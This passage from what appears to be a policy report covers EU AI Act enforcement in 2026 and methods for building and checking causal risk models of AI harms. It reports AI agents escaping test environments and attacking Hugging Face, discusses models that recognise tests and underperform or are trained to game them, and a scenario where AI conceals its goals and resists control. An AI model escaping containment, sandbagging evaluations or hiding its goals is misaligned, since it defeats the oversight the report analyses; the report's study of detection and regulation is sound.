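California's SB 53 relies on the same documents. Large frontier developers must publish their frameworks, which gives the public more to read than the Code does, and the frameworks must cover models that a company uses only internally. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined at most $1 million per violation, and it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The EU's maximum fine for a company with $20 billion in yearly sales would be $600 million. Fining companies for broken promises also encourages them to promise little and keep their frameworks vague. Rules about what a framework must contain reduce that problem.

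### Enforcement since August 2026

*The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* (European Commission, 2026) calls technical talks between the AI Office and developers the "first tool of choice". If talks fail, the AI Office can demand information, test a model, order safeguards, fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, or require it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

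A regulation that took effect on 10 August 2026 gives the European Commission unusually broad power to test models. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), the Commission can demand the same access as a developer's own staff, including to the model's parameters and source code. It can also have the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators did, since a company that could see the tests could prepare its next model for them. In urgent cases, the Commission can order temporary measures before it opens proceedings if there is initial evidence of a breach.

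The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Borak (2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*) reported that the requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The safety questions covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of models after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

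Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that only about ten companies with the most advanced models received those questions, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko"*. That is within the range of five to 15 companies that the chairs of the Code had in mind. The AI Office therefore seems to be concentrating on the most advanced models, even though the compute threshold covers more and more models that are less advanced. This makes the outdated threshold less of a burden in practice, but it may also mean that nobody is checking whether companies just above the threshold meet their legal duties.

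The AI agents' break-ins that summer were the Commission's first hard case. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September a spokesman said the Commission could, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents. Their answers arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents IA* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December or January. Officially, the Commission has only sent questions and is assessing the replies.

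The companies may answer that the Act doesn't apply, because it exempts some research and the agents were still in tests. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply once a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. On that reading, the regulator couldn't step in until containment had failed, though developers would still have a reason to contain their agents because they could be fined if the agents escaped.

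The Code commits its signatories to more than that, including assessing risks throughout a model's development. They must also report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. If this rule applied to the attack on Hugging Face, the five days ran from OpenAI's discovery on 20 July, so OpenAI's deadline fell two weeks after the attack began.

Formal proceedings in December would begin about five months after the attack, and by then the developer might already have replaced the model whose safeguards the Commission was investigating. Temporary measures are faster. A recall is also faster if the developer runs the model on its own servers and can switch it off.

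| Step | Assumption | Intervention | Indicator | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company develops a model with dangerous abilities | Training compute tracks dangerous ability | Presumption of systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP | Compute needed to match a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 | About 4 × 10²³ FLOP if efficiency triples each year (2026) |
| A dangerous model stays below the threshold | Someone notices it | Designation by the Commission | Staff and experts who follow smaller models | Panel of 60 experts; staffing judged inadequate |
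| Someone uses a model to manipulate voters or officials | Persuasion in a study carries over to real decisions | Capability tiers and safeguards for manipulation | Persuasion compared with human experts; voters reached | Nearly three times the effect of canvassers on donations (June 2026); no data on voters reached |
| A company releases a model that is too risky | Its tiers reflect a level of risk that society would accept | If-then commitments in safety frameworks | SaferAI's scores for frameworks | Median 18%; all below 25% on risk tolerance (December 2025) |
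| A model causes harm during testing or after release | The law applies, and the Commission acts before the harm spreads | Information requests, fines and recalls | Time from an incident to formal proceedings | About five months after the Hugging Face attack, with none officially open (December 2026) |

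## How causal chains are tested and kept up to date

The EU's Code of Practice tells developers to model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods but doesn't define them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, by Jackson and colleagues, draws on a workshop with 22 specialists and finds no consensus on what the state of the art is. Methods for checking and updating risk models are among the least developed in the field. A causal chain can look convincing at every step and still be wrong, so anyone who bases a policy on one needs a way to check it.

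### Checking a chain against the record

The standard check is *backtesting*, which means comparing what a risk model would have predicted with what happened. Insurers can test a flood model against flood records. For AI, backtesting is possible only for harms that have already happened many times, such as ransomware, and Jackson and colleagues list obstacles even there:

- Sources differ widely on how much damage attacks cause. If one puts a year's losses at $300 million and another at $900 million, neither can refute a forecast of $500 million.
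- Incident reports often leave out which tools the attackers used, and databases of software flaws don't usually record whether AI played a part.
- Developers publicise their successes more than their failures.
- The baseline is disappearing. As criminals build AI into their ordinary work, analysts lose the data on attacks without it. Experiments with recruited participants may become the only way to measure uplift.

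Nobody can backtest a model of a catastrophe that has never happened, and waiting for one would defeat the purpose. The workshop didn't resolve this problem, but it suggested testing single links. For example, the result of the laboratory trial with novices was far below the forecasts, which exposed an error in one link of the biological chain without an attack taking place.

Murray and colleagues want to publish their predictions before such experiments so that they can't reinterpret the results afterwards. They also predict that once AI models solve nearly all of BountyBench, double-extortion attacks per ransomware group will rise enough for security firms to notice. Outsiders could check this prediction, but a rise would be hard to interpret because AI models and attacks are changing at the same time, and criminals may have only just learned to use an older model.

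Since experiments are expensive, analysts need to know which links matter most. In a *sensitivity analysis*, they vary one input at a time and record how much the result changes. In the small-firm ransomware scenario, the number of groups could be from one to 40, which changes the estimated damage fortyfold. The success rate of the "gathering data" step could be from 75 to 95 per cent, which changes the estimate by only about a quarter. Better data on the number of groups would therefore be far more valuable. However, a result that barely changes when the inputs do can still be wrong, because the chain may be missing something.

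### Testing the experts

SaferAI also tested whether a reviewer would notice false probabilities. It took 12 probabilities for the small-firm scenario, replaced three with false values, rewrote the reasons to match, and asked a cybersecurity specialist to review all 12.

| Step | Original estimate | False estimate | Reviewer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running malicious code | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high; suggested 60% |
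| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 90% | A little high |
| Gathering data | 90% | 25% | Unlikely to be much of an obstacle |

The reviewer objected to all three false values. Someone picking three of the 12 values at random would have a 1 in 220 chance of choosing exactly those. But Murray and colleagues had warned him that some values might be false, and they published only his comments on those three. A reviewer who objected to all 12 would also have caught them, so the test needs repeating with more reviewers and a count of false alarms.

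The planted errors also show a weakness of backtesting. One error makes the figure for gathering data too low by a factor of 3.6, but the other two partly offset it, so the chance of a successful attack falls only from 6.4 to 3.9 per cent. Comparing total losses with the record would probably not reveal the errors, but checking each step would.

Human reviewers and panels are slow; a three-round Delphi study typically takes three to four months. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, tested whether simulated experts could do the same work. Since nobody can observe the true value of most quantities in a risk model, they checked whether the simulated experts were accurate on similar questions with known answers and improved when given more relevant evidence, as any reliable estimator should.

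For the first property, they hid one AI agent's score on a hacking benchmark and asked a panel of five simulated experts to estimate it from the other agents' scores. On three benchmarks, panels run on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. Using the other agents' average score as the estimate gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

For the second, Lorenz and Fritz withheld the names of the agents and benchmarks, and the estimates lost most or all of their relation to the real scores. Most of the accuracy came back when they revealed the agents' names, so the panels were relying largely on what they knew about each AI model. Knowing that a strong model will do well on a hacking test is different from knowing how much it would help a criminal, which is what a causal chain needs.

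For that question, simulated panels can only be compared with human experts, who disagree among themselves. In a study of malware development, two human panels differed by 16.6 points on average, while the panel simulated by GPT-5.1 was within 5 points of one of them. The simulated panels did worse on open-ended quantities, such as the number of attackers, and on distant forecasts. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated a study of melting ice sheets with two AI models, both estimated sea-level rise by 2050 under high warming at about half the human experts' median.

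One of the simulated panels' errors revealed an ambiguous question. In the ransomware study, the panels' estimates of the average ransom were well below the baseline. The briefing gave both the share of victims who pay (30 per cent) and the average payment ($550,000), and the panels' written reasoning showed that most of the simulated experts had multiplied the two, although the question was about the payment alone. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates were within 6 per cent of the human median. Reconvening a human panel over one ambiguous question would rarely be worth the expense.

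Agreement within a simulated panel is weak evidence, though. After discussion, simulated experts with different backgrounds but the same underlying AI model differed by only half a point. The same expert profile on two different models differed by 4.4 points. Five profiles on one model are therefore closer to one opinion than to five. Jackson and colleagues add that the estimates come from the same kind of system whose risks they measure, and that a more capable model might skew them. Simulated panels are best suited to rerunning an assessment quickly when new evidence arrives, with people checking the answers.

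### Steps that move together

Each step in SaferAI's chain is assigned a probability given success at the step before, which accounts for one kind of dependence. An analyst's errors can also be related. Someone who has underestimated how well AI writes malware has probably also underestimated how well it avoids detection, because AI models tend to improve at both together. According to Jackson and colleagues, most current risk models treat their parameters as independent.

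A shared cause makes it more likely that every step in a chain will succeed, as with the insurer's skilled and clumsy attackers, and the effect grows quickly as the chain gets longer. Suppose each step succeeds 70 per cent of the time if next year's AI models are strong and 30 per cent if they are weak, and both cases are equally likely. Two unrelated steps, each with the same 50 per cent average, would both succeed 25 per cent of the time. With the shared cause, the figure is (0.7² + 0.3²) / 2, or 29 per cent.

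| Steps | Pairs that may be correlated | Result if steps are unrelated | Result if all depend on the same ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 29% |
| 5 | 10 | 3.1% | 8.5% |
| 10 | 45 | 0.1% | 1.4% |

With ten steps, ignoring the shared cause makes the estimate too low by a factor of about 14. Analysts have almost no data on any of the 45 correlations between steps, so estimating them all would be hopeless. Adding one node for the strength of AI models and connecting it to every step is simpler. Some links are still easy to forget. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't connect the number of attackers to the chance of success, although a crime that works more often should attract more criminals.

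Some harms also reinforce themselves. A standard Bayesian network can't show this because it calculates each node from earlier ones, so it can't contain loops. In the job-loss chain, suppose AI directly eliminates 100 jobs, and each lost job reduces spending enough to eliminate another 0.5 jobs. A diagram that counts this effect once gives 150 lost jobs, but the full series (100 + 50 + 25 + …) adds up to 200. If each lost job eliminates another 0.8 jobs instead, the totals are 180 and 500. A diagram without the loop therefore understates how much the total depends on the strength of the feedback.

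An analyst can get around this by drawing a separate copy of the diagram for each month and feeding each month's results into the next. But over a year, a ten-parameter model then grows to 120 parameters and 7,140 pairs. *Agent-based modelling* instead simulates many people or firms that react to one another, which also requires many assumptions. Analysts could also keep the diagram simple and redraw it often, though workshop participants doubted that the field had the resources to keep up.

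### What nuclear engineers had

The 1975 Reactor Safety Study showed that engineers could use fault trees and event trees to estimate the probability of a disaster too rare to estimate from past cases. In 1978, a review group set up by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and led by the physicist Harold Lewis supported the method but concluded that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates. The commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979.

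Engineers kept using the method because it suited reactors. A reactor has known parts, its pumps and valves fail often enough to count the failures, and its design changes slowly enough for a long study to be useful. Lorenz and Fritz note that a 1990 assessment of five American plants took several hundred experts and several years.

None of this holds for AI. As Touzet and colleagues explain, developers don't assemble a model from parts they designed. Training adjusts billions or trillions of values to fit data, so there is no blueprint from which to list the ways the model can fail. Developers would also have replaced the model several times before a study like the one in 1990 was finished. And criminals look for ways around safeguards, which is a different problem from a valve failing.

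Touzet and colleagues compared five mature industries (nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines) and found that all of them combine estimates of overall risk with fixed guarantees against unacceptable events. In aviation, for example, the US regulator requires that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. That is one failure in about 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft, which is too rare to confirm by watching aircraft fly, so engineers have to show from the design that they meet the requirement.

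Touzet and colleagues want similar guarantees for the most severe AI risks, but concede that current models are too opaque to provide them. They call for research on AI systems whose safety can be proved. Until that research succeeds, firm guarantees would have to come from the model's surroundings, such as a test computer with no internet connection. The break-ins of 2026 showed that such barriers work only if people set them up correctly.

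### Keeping the assumptions current

Jackson and colleagues think tracking a chain's assumptions is more practical than validating the whole chain. Analysts would list the assumptions behind each number, along with the evidence for each assumption and their confidence in it. They would then watch incident databases, intelligence reports and records of how people use AI models for signs that an assumption has failed.

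Workshop participants didn't agree on how often to update a risk model, but most thought new evidence should prompt a review and that a fixed schedule was not enough. The evidence could be a much more capable AI model, a new kind of attack, a surprising test result or the failure of a core assumption. A yearly review would come too late after a sudden advance and waste effort in a year when little changed.

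In 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, ran a project that shows how to choose what to watch. Over two days, about 20 forecasters and specialists identified developments that would push the world towards each of four scenarios for 2030. They ranked these developments and wrote forecasting questions about the 20 or so most important ones and the policies that might affect them. For example, they put the chance that more than ten developers would be at the frontier in 2030 at either 51 or 68 per cent, depending on policy towards computer hardware. Only five or six people answered each question on average, and Metaculus warned against treating the forecasts as authoritative, but they can at least be compared with what happens.

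One group also wrote a detailed story in which the world agrees to pause AI development. In the story, OpenAI develops GPT-5 in mid-2025, which was about right. The story also assumed, wrongly, that export controls would keep China at least five years behind. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes the release of a cheaply trained model by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025 as part of the end of America's uncontested lead. The story's treaty depended on the five-year gap, because China accepted limits on training in return for access to chips, an offer worth much less to a country that has nearly caught up. A planner who had listed the gap as an assumption the plan depended on would have known in early 2025 that the plan needed work.

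Forecasts also affect where a government should set its trigger values. If forecasters expect a capability years later than it arrives, as most did with AI matching a top team of virologists, a trigger based on their forecasts will leave too little time to act. Suppose a government thinks the danger begins when AI can complete 40-hour tasks, and that safeguards take a year to build. If it expects the length of tasks AI can complete to double every 8.4 months, it will set its trigger at 15 hours to have a year's warning. But if the length doubles every 4.2 months, as the UK AI Security Institute has estimated, AI will go from 15 to 40 hours in six months, and the safeguards will be six months late. To have a year's warning at that rate, the government would have to set the trigger at about 5.5 hours.

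Setting every trigger early would risk false alarms, because a high test score doesn't always mean a real threat, as the laboratory trial showed. An early trigger is therefore best used to start slow preparatory work, such as designing safeguards or recruiting people for a trial.

Someone also has to maintain the model. Some workshop participants wanted developers to produce the first version, because they know their systems best, and outside evaluators to challenge it with independent information. An organisation that sells services to a developer shouldn't later audit that developer's model. Touzet and colleagues outline a similar arrangement, in which regulators require developers to model risks, independent experts audit the results, and regulators compare them with a risk level set in advance.

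Developers may be reluctant to share what they find. Jackson and colleagues offer aviation as a model, where NASA runs a reporting system because airlines hesitated to give incident data directly to their regulator. They also suggest publishing the structure of a risk model while sharing sensitive figures only with trusted bodies, and protecting people who report a danger before anyone has fixed it.

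The workshop considered an international body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which combines the results of many independent models. But governments can pressure a body that works by consensus, and the panel has tended to understate how fast the climate is changing. AI companies and the countries that host them would have similar reasons to want low estimates.

### False precision, missing routes and gamed tests

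A fair criticism of quantified chains is that more detail often makes them look more reliable than they are. If the data are poor, an analyst who splits one uncertain step into five has to multiply five guesses. Workshop participants worried that the result would seem accurate while depending heavily on weak assumptions.

They reply that a model with unreliable totals can still rank policies. Suppose one model puts annual damage from ransomware at $100 million and another at $900 million, but in both, backups prevent more damage than patching. A government can then choose backups without knowing which total is right. This works only if the two models have different weaknesses, because models that omit the same step can agree and both be wrong. Ranking also doesn't help a regulator decide whether a risk is above a fixed limit, since that depends on the total.

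Missing routes are harder to deal with. Engineers sometimes add a *leak term* to allow for causes that nobody has drawn. In the insurer's case, the two known routes gave a yearly risk of theft of 5.9 per cent. Allowing 3 per cent for unknown routes raises it to 1 − (0.96 × 0.98 × 0.97), or 8.7 per cent. Murray and colleagues set this term to zero to keep their method simple, but acknowledged that they may have missed some routes. Zero is almost certainly too low, though there is no good way to choose another value.

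Without such an allowance, a total is best read as a lower bound. It can justify action when the risk from known routes alone exceeds what a government will accept, but it can't show that a system is safe, because the missing routes might be the dangerous ones.

Indicators can also stop working once decisions depend on them. A developer may train a model to do well on a test that attracts customers, or make less effort on one that would bring new duties. A model that recognises a test may also perform below its ability. Tests that miss part of what an AI model can do add the same source of error to every estimate based on them, and Murray and colleagues expect this error to outweigh any other number in the calculation.

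Regulators can make tests harder to game by keeping some of them secret. If a model's score on a published test rises by 30 points but its score on a similar secret test rises by only five, most of the gain probably comes from preparing for the published test. Deliberate underperformance is harder to catch because it can lower both scores. Outside teams can look for it by training the model on the dangerous task and checking whether its score jumps after very little training. How well these methods work depends on the testing body's staff and its access to the model.

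### Choosing policies that work in many futures

A government can look for policies that do reasonably well whichever account of the future proves right, instead of improving one causal chain. *AI Scenarios 2030*, which the Government Office for Science wrote for this purpose, argues that more data and better probabilities won't remove the uncertainty when even the range of possible outcomes is unknown.

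The office built its first set of scenarios in 2023 from five uncertainties, each with two extreme outcomes. The team kept the 13 of 32 possible combinations that made sense, and experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative. The 2026 edition rewrites the scenarios around six uncertainties: AI's capability, access to it, its security, its adoption, its effect on jobs, and international cooperation. It gives no probabilities for the scenarios, and it leaves out any new action by the British government so that officials can test their own policies.

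The table applies two policies from earlier sections to the five scenarios. The last two columns are inferences from the scenarios, because the office doesn't assess these policies.

| Scenario | Situation by 2030 | Safeguards on closed models | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Progress slows and few people lose their jobs | Help, but less as open models catch up | Helps the few who need it |
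| Open Frontier | Open models nearly match closed ones, and attackers outpace defenders | Easy to avoid | Helps, often at lower pay |
| Augmented Growth | AI can do most remote work, but people stay involved and many new jobs appear | Help | Helps |
| Transformation Economy | AI replaces many workers, and open models are about 18 months behind | Delay misuse by about 18 months | Fails many, since only half find new work |
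| Take-Off | AI outperforms experts at nearly everything and conceals its goals | Do little about the AI's own goals | Fails most people |

Neither policy works in every scenario. Tested backups, faster patching and earlier outbreak detection do better across the first four, because they don't depend on who has access to the best AI.

The case for such measures is strongest when one uncertain assumption decides whether a policy works. Suppose a government can afford either restrictions on the strongest models or better defences. Suppose also that the restrictions prevent 100 units of harm if closed models stay well ahead but only 10 if open models catch up, while the defences prevent 60 either way. The restrictions prevent more harm on average if the chance that closed models stay ahead is above about 56 per cent. An analyst who puts it at 80 per cent would choose them. But if the true chance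 is 40 per cent, the restrictions prevent only 46 units on average, compared with 60 for the defences. Given how often forecasters have misjudged AI, a policy that doesn't depend on getting this chance right has an advantage.

But if closed models do stay ahead, choosing the defences gives the government 40 fewer units of protection. If the analyst's estimate of 80 per cent was correct, the average loss is 22 units. A government with good evidence for one chain would waste that evidence by acting as if every future were equally plausible.

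Officials can also test a policy's robustness only against futures that someone has written down. The office warns that its scenarios generally assume more capable AI will be used more widely, which might not happen. It also gives no likelihoods, so an official who simply counts the scenarios in which a policy works is implicitly treating them as equally likely.

The biggest loss from looking for policies that do well in every scenario may be a measure that matters in only one. A plan for disconnecting AI systems that resist control might be rejected because it would cost money and do little good in Slow Burn or Augmented Growth. In Take-Off, it could matter more than everything else on the list. To decide whether to fund it, a government still has to estimate how likely Take-Off is and work out, step by step, whether the plan would succeed.
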